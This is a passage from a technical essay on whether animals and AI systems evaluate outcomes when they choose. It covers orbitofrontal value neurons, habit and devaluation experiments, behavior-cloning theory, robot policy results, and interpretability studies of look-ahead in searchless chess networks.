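Hayden and Niv argue mainly against a narrower idea of value: a single number that gives the worth of any item on one common scale, so that a brain could compare an apple with an hour of leisure. Many neuroscientists think the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represents such numbers, because neurons there fire more for rewards an animal prefers.

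Hayden and Niv reply that many things correlate with preference, including attention, arousal and the planned movement. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like the result of a comparison than like values used to make one. They could also be value signals rescaled to fit the neurons' limited firing rates, but Hayden and Niv find the first explanation simpler.

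*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) identified a similar problem with reports of action values in the striatum. Standard analyses could mistake neurons that encode the probability of a choice for neurons that encode the value of an action, even in a model that learned its policy without computing any values.

Behavior offers some support for direct policy learning. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, people learned which of two options paid out more often and which of two others led to losses less often. When they later had to choose between the worse paying option and the better loss-making one, they tended to choose the loss-making one. Learning which option to favor in each pair would produce this mistake, but so would learning values relative to each pair's average. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*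 found that a policy-learning model fit the behavior of nine mice significantly better than a matched value-learning model.

On the other side, Sripada cites brain-imaging studies in which activity in certain regions increases with the expected value of very different goods, including food, money and social gains, and predicts how people trade them off. Rolls and colleagues (2025) describe neurons in the primate orbitofrontal cortex that respond less to a food's taste, sight or smell once the animal has eaten its fill of it. Neurons that only identified the food should not do this, so these neurons reflect what the food is worth at the moment. That doesn't establish that they use a common scale for all goods or that the animal uses them when it chooses.

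Interfering with orbitofrontal cortex gives a more direct test. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that electrically stimulating the region altered monkeys' choices between juices. But Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, found that silencing it in rats as they made a choice had no effect, while silencing it later in the trial impaired learning. The results may differ because the monkeys were comparing drinks on offer, while the rats were relying on what they had learned from earlier trials.

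Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons use a common scale. If they do, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together for the first time should produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this.

Even if the brain doesn't value options on a common scale, animals may still evaluate outcomes when they choose. Someone choosing between two apartments can compare rents and, if they are similar, compare neighborhoods, without giving either apartment an overall score. That person still ranks the possible outcomes. Only the proposal that the brain learns policies directly would remove evaluation from the moment of choice.

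### What the lever test can and cannot decide

Passing the test is especially informative when the experimenter uses illness, because the rat has never felt ill after pressing the lever. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad. So moderately trained rats have at least a small world model and use an outcome's current value to decide what to do.

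Failing the test is harder to interpret. De Wit and colleagues note that an individual who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak planning, because the test measures only the balance between them. Failure also doesn't show what a habit consists of. All the mechanisms below except planning ignore devaluation at first. The mechanisms would behave differently from one another, though, if each controlled lever pressing alone and food never came.

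| Mechanism | What it stores about pressing | First presses after devaluation | Tendency to press after many presses without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which food follows, and its worth | Fewer | Falls |
| Cached value | Expected reward | Unchanged | Falls |
| Repetition | How consistently the rat has pressed | Unchanged | Rises |
| Simple policy gradient | A weight for pressing | Unchanged | Unchanged |
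| Policy gradient with a critic | A weight for pressing | Unchanged | Falls |

These mechanisms may all operate at once in an intact rat, so its eventual stopping doesn't show which one is behind its habit. Doubling the reward during training would help separate cached values from repetition, as at the fork, provided the rats still pressed equally often.

### How far a habit can reach

Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, then tested them when they were full, with no food delivered. As Drummond and Niv describe it, the rats pressed the lever as much as before but pulled the chain much less. They still started working for food they no longer wanted, but tended to stop before the last step.

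The lever press was more remote from the food, yet it was the action that did not depend on the food's value. This is the opposite of what one would expect if actions needed more evaluation the further they were from their results. In Daw and colleagues' model, this happens because errors build up when planning further ahead. Drummond and Niv compare the rats to expert chess players, who in the middle of a game rely on a general sense of which positions are good, and calculate all the relevant moves only near the end.

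Habits can also join several actions into one unit. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* includes a reviewer's list of features of habits, among them fast, unvarying execution and the "chunking" of actions. Chunks would make planning easier. In the ten-step task with 1,024 paths, an agent that chose twice between two five-step chunks would have only four sequences to compare. It could evaluate its choice of chunks without evaluating the steps inside them.

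The rat experiments cover only two or three actions, so they don't establish how long a sequence can run on habit alone. Everyday routes suggest that it can be much longer. Each turn on the way home leads to the junction that prompts the next turn, much as one brick prompts another in the simulated wasp nests. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has moved house and, while talking to a friend, makes the wrong turn toward the old address. The habit formed because that turn used to lead home, but it contains no information about where the turn leads now.

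## Robots and programs trained to copy demonstrations

In the repetition model of habit, one brain system copies choices that another made by weighing their results. Engineers do something similar in behavior cloning. They record a demonstrator, often a person steering a robot arm by remote control, and train a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual training objective, which is to find the policy π that minimizes

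Σ ln (1 / π(a | s)).

The sum covers every recorded situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took there. A step adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if that probability was 0.99.

No reward appears in the formula or in the data. At the fork, a demonstrator who goes left and opens box 2 produces two records, "fork, left" and "left room, box 2". These records would be the same whether the box held 10, 1,000 or nothing. A demonstrator who always went right would produce a copy that always went right, and Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator is any good. Each training step changes the weights in the direction ∇ ln π(a | s), which is the REINFORCE update without the factor R. The lever-pressing learner needed R to distinguish good actions from bad ones, but the copier relies on the demonstrator to have chosen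 good ones.

### How small errors compound

Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. One wrong action can put a robot or program trained on them in a situation the demonstrator never faced. It has no example to copy there, so its next action can take it even further from the demonstrations.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound, proved earlier by Ross and Bagnell, on how much worse a copy can perform than its demonstrator. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the copy would choose wrongly in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's situations. It would make Tε wrong choices on average along the demonstrator's path. Each can add loss on up to T steps, so the copy's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.01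 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the total loss over 100 steps can never exceed 100.

The bound is not too pessimistic, though. A policy that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right also has an error rate of 1%, and it can lose the whole run. If a policy has a 1% chance of error at every step, and an error spoils that step and all later ones, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

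Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers run the copy, ask the demonstrator for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and retrain. After enough rounds, the extra loss grows as uTε, where ε is now the copy's error rate in situations it reaches itself, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over afterward. For a car on a wide road, u is small because a driver can steer back. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. With u = 1 and the same numbers as above, uTε is 1 instead of 100.

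The demonstrator's corrections contain no rewards either. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to copy a human driver in a racing game and a near-optimal planner in *Super Mario Bros.*, and DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods in both games.

### When a longer task is no harder to copy

Plain copying can do much better than T²ε suggests. Foster and colleagues measure the copy's errors over whole runs instead of single steps. The copy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations until the copy first departs from the demonstrator. So however long the copy wanders afterward, its shortfall can't exceed the chance that it departs at all during a run, multiplied by R, which here is the most a whole run can earn.

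If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

8R ln(2N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrated runs. With R = 1, a million candidates and 10,000 runs, the shortfall is below 0.016 with 99% probability, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The result has three main conditions. The candidates must include the demonstrator's own policy. The copier must use one policy throughout, as a neural network does, rather than learn a separate one for each step. And the total reward must not grow with the length of the run. If every step can earn 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, or to T² if the copier also learns a separate policy for each step. Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to copy, because the shortfall then generally falls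 only in proportion to 1/√n.

In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*, programs trained to copy demonstrations did about equally well at every length tested, or slightly better in longer games.

The first condition is hard to meet if the demonstrator plans. In the game between Arthur and Merlin, for example, there is probably no compact policy that takes the planner's actions, so a small network could not copy them. But where a suitable policy exists, a late reward does not make it harder to copy. The case for evaluation began with the problem of working out which early steps led to a distant result, and a copier doesn't have to solve that problem because the demonstration already includes the right early steps.

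### Why motor commands are harder to copy than moves in a game

The argument about whole runs requires the copier to match the demonstrator's actions exactly. It can do this when it picks from a list, such as the legal moves in a game. But motor commands are continuous, so a robot's commands will nearly always differ slightly from the demonstrator's, starting at the first step.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that small imitation errors can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In their construction, the error grows at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. After 100 steps, which take two seconds for a robot running at 50 steps a second, this factor is about 131.

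The construction uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the copier faces, so a policy that imitates them closely may make the wrong corrections. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Knowing the rewards would not help the copier. The proof covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including methods that estimate values from them. The copier lacks information about how the system responds to its actions, which is part of a world model rather than outcome evaluation.

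The proof applies to smooth policies whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Engineers can keep errors from compounding by having the policy commit to several actions at a time, or by using diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent this.

### How well copied robots work

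Most general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They can complete tasks that last about a minute, but not reliably. In tests reported in *Foresight* (2026), a robot arm picked up three toys in 48% of 44 attempts, each about 1,700 steps long. *TempoFit* (2026) trained π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on 100 demonstrations for each of three long tasks, such as placing three vegetables on a tray in order, and it succeeded 57%, 81% and 67% of the time. According to *Behavior-Skill* (2026), such models typically exceed 80% on short tasks, but the best reported result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household tasks, was 31.4%.

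Some of the failures come from a lack of memory. When *TempoFit* gave π0.5 access to its own earlier internal states, the three success rates rose to 67%, 86% and 81%. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the model on a task in which the same camera image calls for different actions at different stages. π0.5 succeeded once in 20 attempts, while an agent that tracked the stage of the task and used a robot model for each part succeeded 13 times. That agent could also check the result of a step and plan again, so its advantage was not due to memory alone.

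The range of the data matters too. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results from the company Figure, whose humanoid robots folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior.

In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models have replaced dedicated robot policies in the top two places for robot control, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

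### What training on outcomes adds

Several groups have trained a cloned policy further on the results of its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) did this at Physical Intelligence in *π*0.6*. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a separate network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success. An action has a positive advantage if it leaves the robot closer to success than the network had predicted. The engineers label each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this label. When the robot is deployed, they always supply the positive label.

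The network that estimates value therefore only sorts the training data. The finished policy runs without it and still predicts recorded actions, but now it predicts the better ones.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. Successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and for the hardest laundry task, and failures fell by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the hardest laundry task, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

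The effect of evaluation is hard to separate out from these gains, because the engineers had already used advantage labels to pretrain the starting policy, and the final policy also learned from new attempts, some with human corrections. The cleanest result comes from T-shirts and shorts, where two rounds of practice without corrections raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. Two other ways of training on the same attempts hardly improved on the starting policy, so the gain also depended on how the training used the outcomes.

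In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left a cloned policy unchanged and added a small actor and critic for the hardest part of each task. The tasks took 30 to 120 seconds, and the hardest parts took 5 to 20. The critic learned to estimate the value of short action sequences, and the actor learned to adjust the cloned policy's proposals to raise that estimate.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compared a policy trained to copy demonstrations with the same policy after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison by Liu and colleagues. It also reports a repeat of their training, which produced results close to theirs.

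| Source | Task | Success after copying | Success after training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Driving in a screw | 20% | 65% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Average of four tasks on real robots | 43% | 75% |
| *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* | Familiar settings | about 78% | about 94% |
| *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* | Unfamiliar settings | about 55% | about 75% |

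Training on outcomes can also produce actions that no demonstrator showed. When Xu and colleagues had a robot plug in an Ethernet cable, the cloned policy often approached the port, backed off and tried again. After training on outcomes, the policy pushed the connector in and, if it got stuck, pressed and wiggled it. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. Training on more human corrections with DAgger produced a policy with a similar success rate that was much slower, because a policy that copies people is limited to their pace.

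So outcome evaluation clearly improves these policies, but it does so during training, and the robot can work without the critic afterward.

### Making the desired result an input

A program trained to copy demonstrations can also learn from bad runs if its training data includes how they turned out. In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts each action from the history so far and the total reward earned over the rest of the run. To use it, a person enters the total reward they want.

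Suppose the recordings at the fork contain all four possible runs. If someone enters 10, the policy goes left and opens box 2, because that is what happened in the run that earned 10. If someone enters 7, it goes right and opens box 4. The number is a target representation, but the person who enters it, not the policy, ranks 10 above 7. If the payoff of box 2 falls to 2, the policy still opens it when someone enters 10.

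Policies trained to reach a requested total reward have trouble combining the good parts of different runs. Suppose an agent at the start can leave through an exit with a reward of 3 or enter a room with two boxes, one empty and one with a reward of 10. In one recorded run, the agent enters the room and opens the empty box. In another, it takes the exit. A third run begins elsewhere, passes through the same room and earns the 10. No run from the start has earned 10, so the policy has no example of what to do at the start when someone asks for 10. The best recorded total from the start is 3, and asking for 3 leads to the exit. Q-learning can combine the runs because it learns from the third that the room is worth 10, then passes this value back to the step from the start into the room.

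Luck causes another problem. If a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, and a safe option always returns 9, a policy asked for 10 will gamble every time and average 1, because only gambles produced a 10 in the training data.

Advantage labels reduce both problems by using a learned average. In the example with the exit, the two recorded runs through the room earned 0 and 10, for an average value of 5. The runs from the start earned 0 and 3, for an average value of 1.5. Entering the room therefore gains 3.5, while taking the exit gains 1.5. If only gains above 2 count as positive, a policy that always receives the positive label enters the room and opens the full box, even though no recorded run did both. The evaluation again takes place before the policy acts.

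### Whether the demonstrator did the evaluating

One objection is that a cloned policy works only because its demonstrator weighed outcomes. People who demonstrate shirt folding to a robot know what a well-folded shirt looks like and correct their movements accordingly. Engineers then choose which recordings to use. *LEAF* (2026), for example, trained its cloned policies on about six hours of recordings, made up of 511 demonstrations, all successful.

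The objection is right about where most of these policies come from, but it doesn't show that they contain an evaluation of outcomes. It resembles Garrabrant's suggestion that an agent-like process may lie in a program's history rather than in the program itself. The demonstrator doesn't have to evaluate outcomes either. A network trained on recordings of the wall-follower would get out of loop-free mazes just as the wall-follower does.

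The four tests also suggest that the evaluation happens outside the policy. A cloned robot usually passes when someone moves the target, because the camera shows the new position. It can get past some obstacles by trying again, as the cloned policy did at the Ethernet port, but larger changes are harder for it to handle. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) added an unfamiliar toy to a table-clearing task, and one policy's score, including credit for partly finished runs, fell from 73.3% to 47.5%. A policy with extra pretraining fell only from 86.6% to 82.5%.

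A robot trained to copy a person should respond differently from that person when the value of the outcome changes. A person stops folding shirts when nobody needs them. A cloned policy receives only images, its joint positions and an instruction, so it should keep folding until someone changes the instruction. In that respect, it resembles an action table with a separate set of entries for each command.

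### Whether a copy inherits the evaluation

A stronger form of the objection is that a system trained to copy a demonstrator who evaluates outcomes may learn to evaluate them too, because that is the best way to predict what the demonstrator will do.

Suppose someone shuffles the payoffs at the fork before each run, and the demonstrator sees the new arrangement and always finds the 10. The recordings cover 12 of the 24 arrangements. A copier could store the 12 answers or learn to look for the largest payoff. Both policies predict the recordings perfectly, so the training objective doesn't favor either. Only the second works in the other 12 arrangements. A copier too small to store every answer would have to find some general rule, and comparing the payoffs is a short rule that works.

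This makes the argument plausible for demonstrations that are varied and too numerous to memorize, but two things weaken it. If the box with the 10 is also red in every recording, "open the red box" predicts the demonstrator's choices equally well without ranking anything. The demonstrator's evaluation also helps prediction only if the choices vary with what the outcomes are worth. Everyone who demonstrates folding wants a folded shirt, so a copier can predict their movements without any measure of how good a folded shirt is. A chess engine's moves and human writing depend on what outcomes are worth in many more ways.

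The same choices can fit different values, so a program that did infer a ranking of outcomes from demonstrations might infer a different one from the demonstrator's. The difference might not show until the program and the demonstrator faced a new situation.

There is some evidence that cloned policies carry information about how well they are doing. *SAFE* (2025) found that one model's internal activity fell into the same region when it was failing, whatever the task. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied 500 simulated runs of the model OpenVLA, about half of them successful. They trained a separate program to predict failure from the model's internal activity. Even while a run could still be saved, the program rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

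A signal that predicts failure counts as an evaluation only if it influences what the agent does. Rogers and colleagues took their readings from the earliest layer of the model's main network, so the signal may largely reflect what the camera shows, such as a gripper hovering beside a pot that isn't moving. They cite experiments in which altering certain internal features changed a robot's behavior, but those features stood for motions and objects. A direct test would be to raise the failure signal in the middle of a good run and see whether the robot changes its approach. One observation suggests that the signal might not affect what the robot does, because the feature most closely linked to failure rose sharply and stayed high while the robot remained almost motionless next to the pot.

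## A chess network that plays without search

Chess is a better test than shirt folding of whether a copy learns to evaluate outcomes. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, explores many continuations before each move and scores the resulting positions. A neural network can learn to give similar answers in one quick computation, without searching. Such a network is an amortized policy because Stockfish does the searching before the network is trained.

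In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the large experiment on which most later work builds. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves from about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

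Stockfish gives its score, c, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted it into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

A one-pawn advantage converts to a win percentage of 59%, and a five-pawn advantage to 86%. The researchers divided the percentage range into 128 equal bins and trained networks to predict the right bin.

The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. A 200-point lead in rating means an expected score of about 76%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and programs may punish its occasional blunders more severely. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable.

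The network can't be working as a lookup table. Only 14.7% of the positions in a set of test games had appeared in training, and most of those were from the opening. For a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of the positions had appeared in training, yet the network completely solved 95.4% of the puzzles. But its skill depends on familiar kinds of positions. A smaller network with 9 million weights had a rating of 2054 against programs in standard chess, but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game.

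### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict, each of which leads to a different kind of player.

The action-value network takes a position and a move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. The player runs it once for every legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest prediction. This is the value table from the fork, except that the network computes the cached values instead of storing them in a list.

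The state-value network receives only a position. An ordinary program makes each legal move on a copy of the board, the network rates the resulting position for the opponent, and the player picks the move with the lowest rating. This is decision-time evaluation one move deep, with the rules coded into the program serving as the world model.

The third player uses behavior cloning. Its network takes a position and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and the player picks the most probable legal one. The training data contain only Stockfish's best move in each position, with no record of how good it was.

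The table compares the three players using networks with 9 million weights. The ratings are relative to the cloned player.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Cloned | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, the networks learned from the same million games. Each position gives the action-value network about 30 examples, one for every legal move, but gives each of the other networks only a single example. When the researchers gave every network 40 million examples, the action-value network no longer outperformed the state-value network. The amount of data therefore explains much of the original gap, but not why the cloned player remained about 250 Elo points behind. A player with a lead of that size would be expected to score about 81%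 of the points in a match.

Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloned player's examples contain too little information. Suppose three moves have winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. The cloning example includes only the first move, so the player can't learn from it that the second is nearly as good and that the third loses, as it could from the values. The researchers expect training on the full range of Stockfish's preferences to close most of the gap. If so, the cloned player is weaker because of the limited information in its training examples, and its weakness doesn't show that a strong player has to compute values as it plays.

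### Drifting in won positions

The action-value player has trouble finishing games it has almost won. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate 100%, however many moves away it was, and any advantage above about 13 pawns falls into the same top bin. In one game, the player could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still have won if the player had followed it through. But the network has no record of its earlier moves, and on the next turn several moves may again share the top value. The player can therefore switch from one winning line to another without finishing any, and each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. It sometimes fails to win such games and may even lose them.

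This failure is good evidence that the player's competence depends on a ranking, because it plays aimlessly when the ranking no longer separates the moves. A value that declined with distance from mate would help. If each further move multiplied the value by 0.99, mate in three would be worth 0.97 and mate in five 0.95. Cloning would not have solved the problem, because the researchers derived the best-move labels from the same tied percentages and broke ties arbitrarily.

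The researchers brought Stockfish back to help the network finish its games. When the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, Stockfish chose among them, so the player did use a little search.

### How strong searchless play is now

Much of the later work uses networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns from games against itself. A Leela network has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal play, both guide a search that visits promising moves more often. The policy head learns to predict each move's share of the visits, so it too imitates a searcher, but its training examples show how much the search explored the alternatives.

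In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) had the same Leela network play in two ways, neither of which looked more than one move ahead. Its rating was 2374 when it played the policy head's first choice, and 2466 when a program tried each legal move and picked the best result according to the value head. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, which picks the move with the highest predicted value, has a rating of 2299 on the same scale. The policy player therefore did slightly better than that network, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Part of the saving comes from a design that suits the geometry of the chessboard. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) had already matched earlier searchless networks with a thirtieth of the computation.

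A player can thus be strong without producing a value when it moves. The value player's 92-point lead over the policy player is hard to interpret because the value player runs the network about 20 times per move and also receives the position after each candidate move as input.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider "grandmaster" too strong a word for any of these networks. Nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, and the only reported games outside online play are five against a player rated 2100. In the paper's tests, the Leela network solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced mate in one move, 92.6% with mate in three and 58.0% with mate in five.

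Search still makes these networks much stronger. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an older Leela network's rating rose from 2292 with its policy head alone to 2858 with 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which uses a separate rating scale, reports that another network rose from 1658 to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

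### Future moves inside the policy network

The policy head outputs no values, but the layers before it might compute what follows from a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network is a transformer, the design used in most language models. It has a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the numbers for the square where the piece would land.

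Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, all with lines of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

They first replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered board. The alteration strongly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Replacing the layer 10 numbers for the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop from 50% to 13% would. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

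They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, and it identified the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

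These results are stronger than those for the failure signal in cloned robots, because interfering with the future move changes what the network plays. But they come from puzzles that Jenner and colleagues chose because look-ahead seemed likely. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest. The researchers do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

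Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. The fifth move often affected the network's choice, and a probe could detect the seventh, though not accurately. How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of squares in the line and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. That distinction is easier to study in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

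### Whether the network compares two lines

A network could represent one future line without comparing it with others. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each given a probability of about one half by the network. Disrupting the network's representation of the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers the longer-term consequences of both first moves.

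This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The network gives each move a score and turns the scores into probabilities using the same rule as the lever-pressing learner. Suppose A and B are the only possible moves, their scores are equal, and the disruption lowers B's score by 1. A's probability then rises from 50% to 73%, although nothing in the computation of A's score has changed. The experiment shows that information about the moves that would follow B raises B's score, but not that the network compares those moves with the ones that would follow A.

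In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation behind individual moves in a newer Leela network. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they identified the 100 internal features that most influenced its probability. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move. Switching off a feature affected later features behind the same move much more than those behind the other. The network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel and to bring them together only when it turns their scores into probabilities.

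That doesn't rule out evaluation, since the searcher at the fork also works out each branch separately before comparing the results. The question is whether a move's score depends on how good its result is.

One position that Lin and colleagues studied in detail gives evidence both for and against the network evaluating outcomes. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. The researchers then took the internal signal for "covered by an enemy rook" from another square and copied it to h7, as if Black could defend that square. The probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%, so it was sensitive to whether the move would work. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability from 28.8% to 91.7%. A player that ranked these moves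 by their results would put immediate checkmate first with or without that pawn.

### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They computed which move the network would play after each layer if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

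The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and cutting the link between the third and first moves still reduced the probability of the correct move. But here the late layers favored cautious moves. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, while the network chose a quiet move in 68% of them. Adjusting the activity in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

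The final layer does far more good than harm, raising the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. The late layers resemble a habit of caution that works well in ordinary games but fails in positions where the best move looks reckless.

In 97% of the puzzles, the value head gave the side to move a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network therefore contains an evaluator that could have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. But using it to compare the two moves requires making each one on a board and running the network again on the resulting position. The policy head picks a move without this step, which a search includes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

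Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a newer Leela network through self-play without search. The value head evaluated each move during training, but the trained network played using only the policy head. The share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to about 94.9%, and no version gained more than 17 rating points. Training mainly promoted moves that the network already ranked near the top. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the correct move had been its second choice, and training never recovered a correct move with an original probability below 5%.

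In the positions where training corrected the network, the original network had typically ranked a winning move near the top, but its value head had given roughly equal chances of winning and losing. A high score for a move is therefore weak evidence that the network has detected what the move achieves.

Puzzles also show only part of how these networks play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of new puzzles, but its rating in full games fell by 258 points. Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles, so it may be of little use for judging how the networks play the quiet positions that make up most of a game.

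### Changing what a draw is worth

Blocking a plan or moving the enemy king doesn't separate these players, because each change simply gives them a new position to respond to. Changing the worth of an outcome does. Normally a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose a player using Leela's value head can choose between two moves:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Normal score | Score if a draw counts 1 |
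|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the player's team needs only a draw to win the match, someone can set the value of a draw to 1, and the player will immediately switch from A to B, the safer move. Its estimates would still be based on both sides playing normally afterward. A player that uses only the policy head has no draw value to change, so it would keep choosing A until someone retrained it.

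The action-value player of Ruoss and colleagues gives each move a single percentage, so it can't distinguish a likely draw from an even chance of winning or losing. It still evaluates outcomes, because choosing the move with the lowest percentage instead of the highest would make it favor losing moves. The same reversal in the cloned player would select the move Stockfish was least likely to choose, which may not be the worst one.

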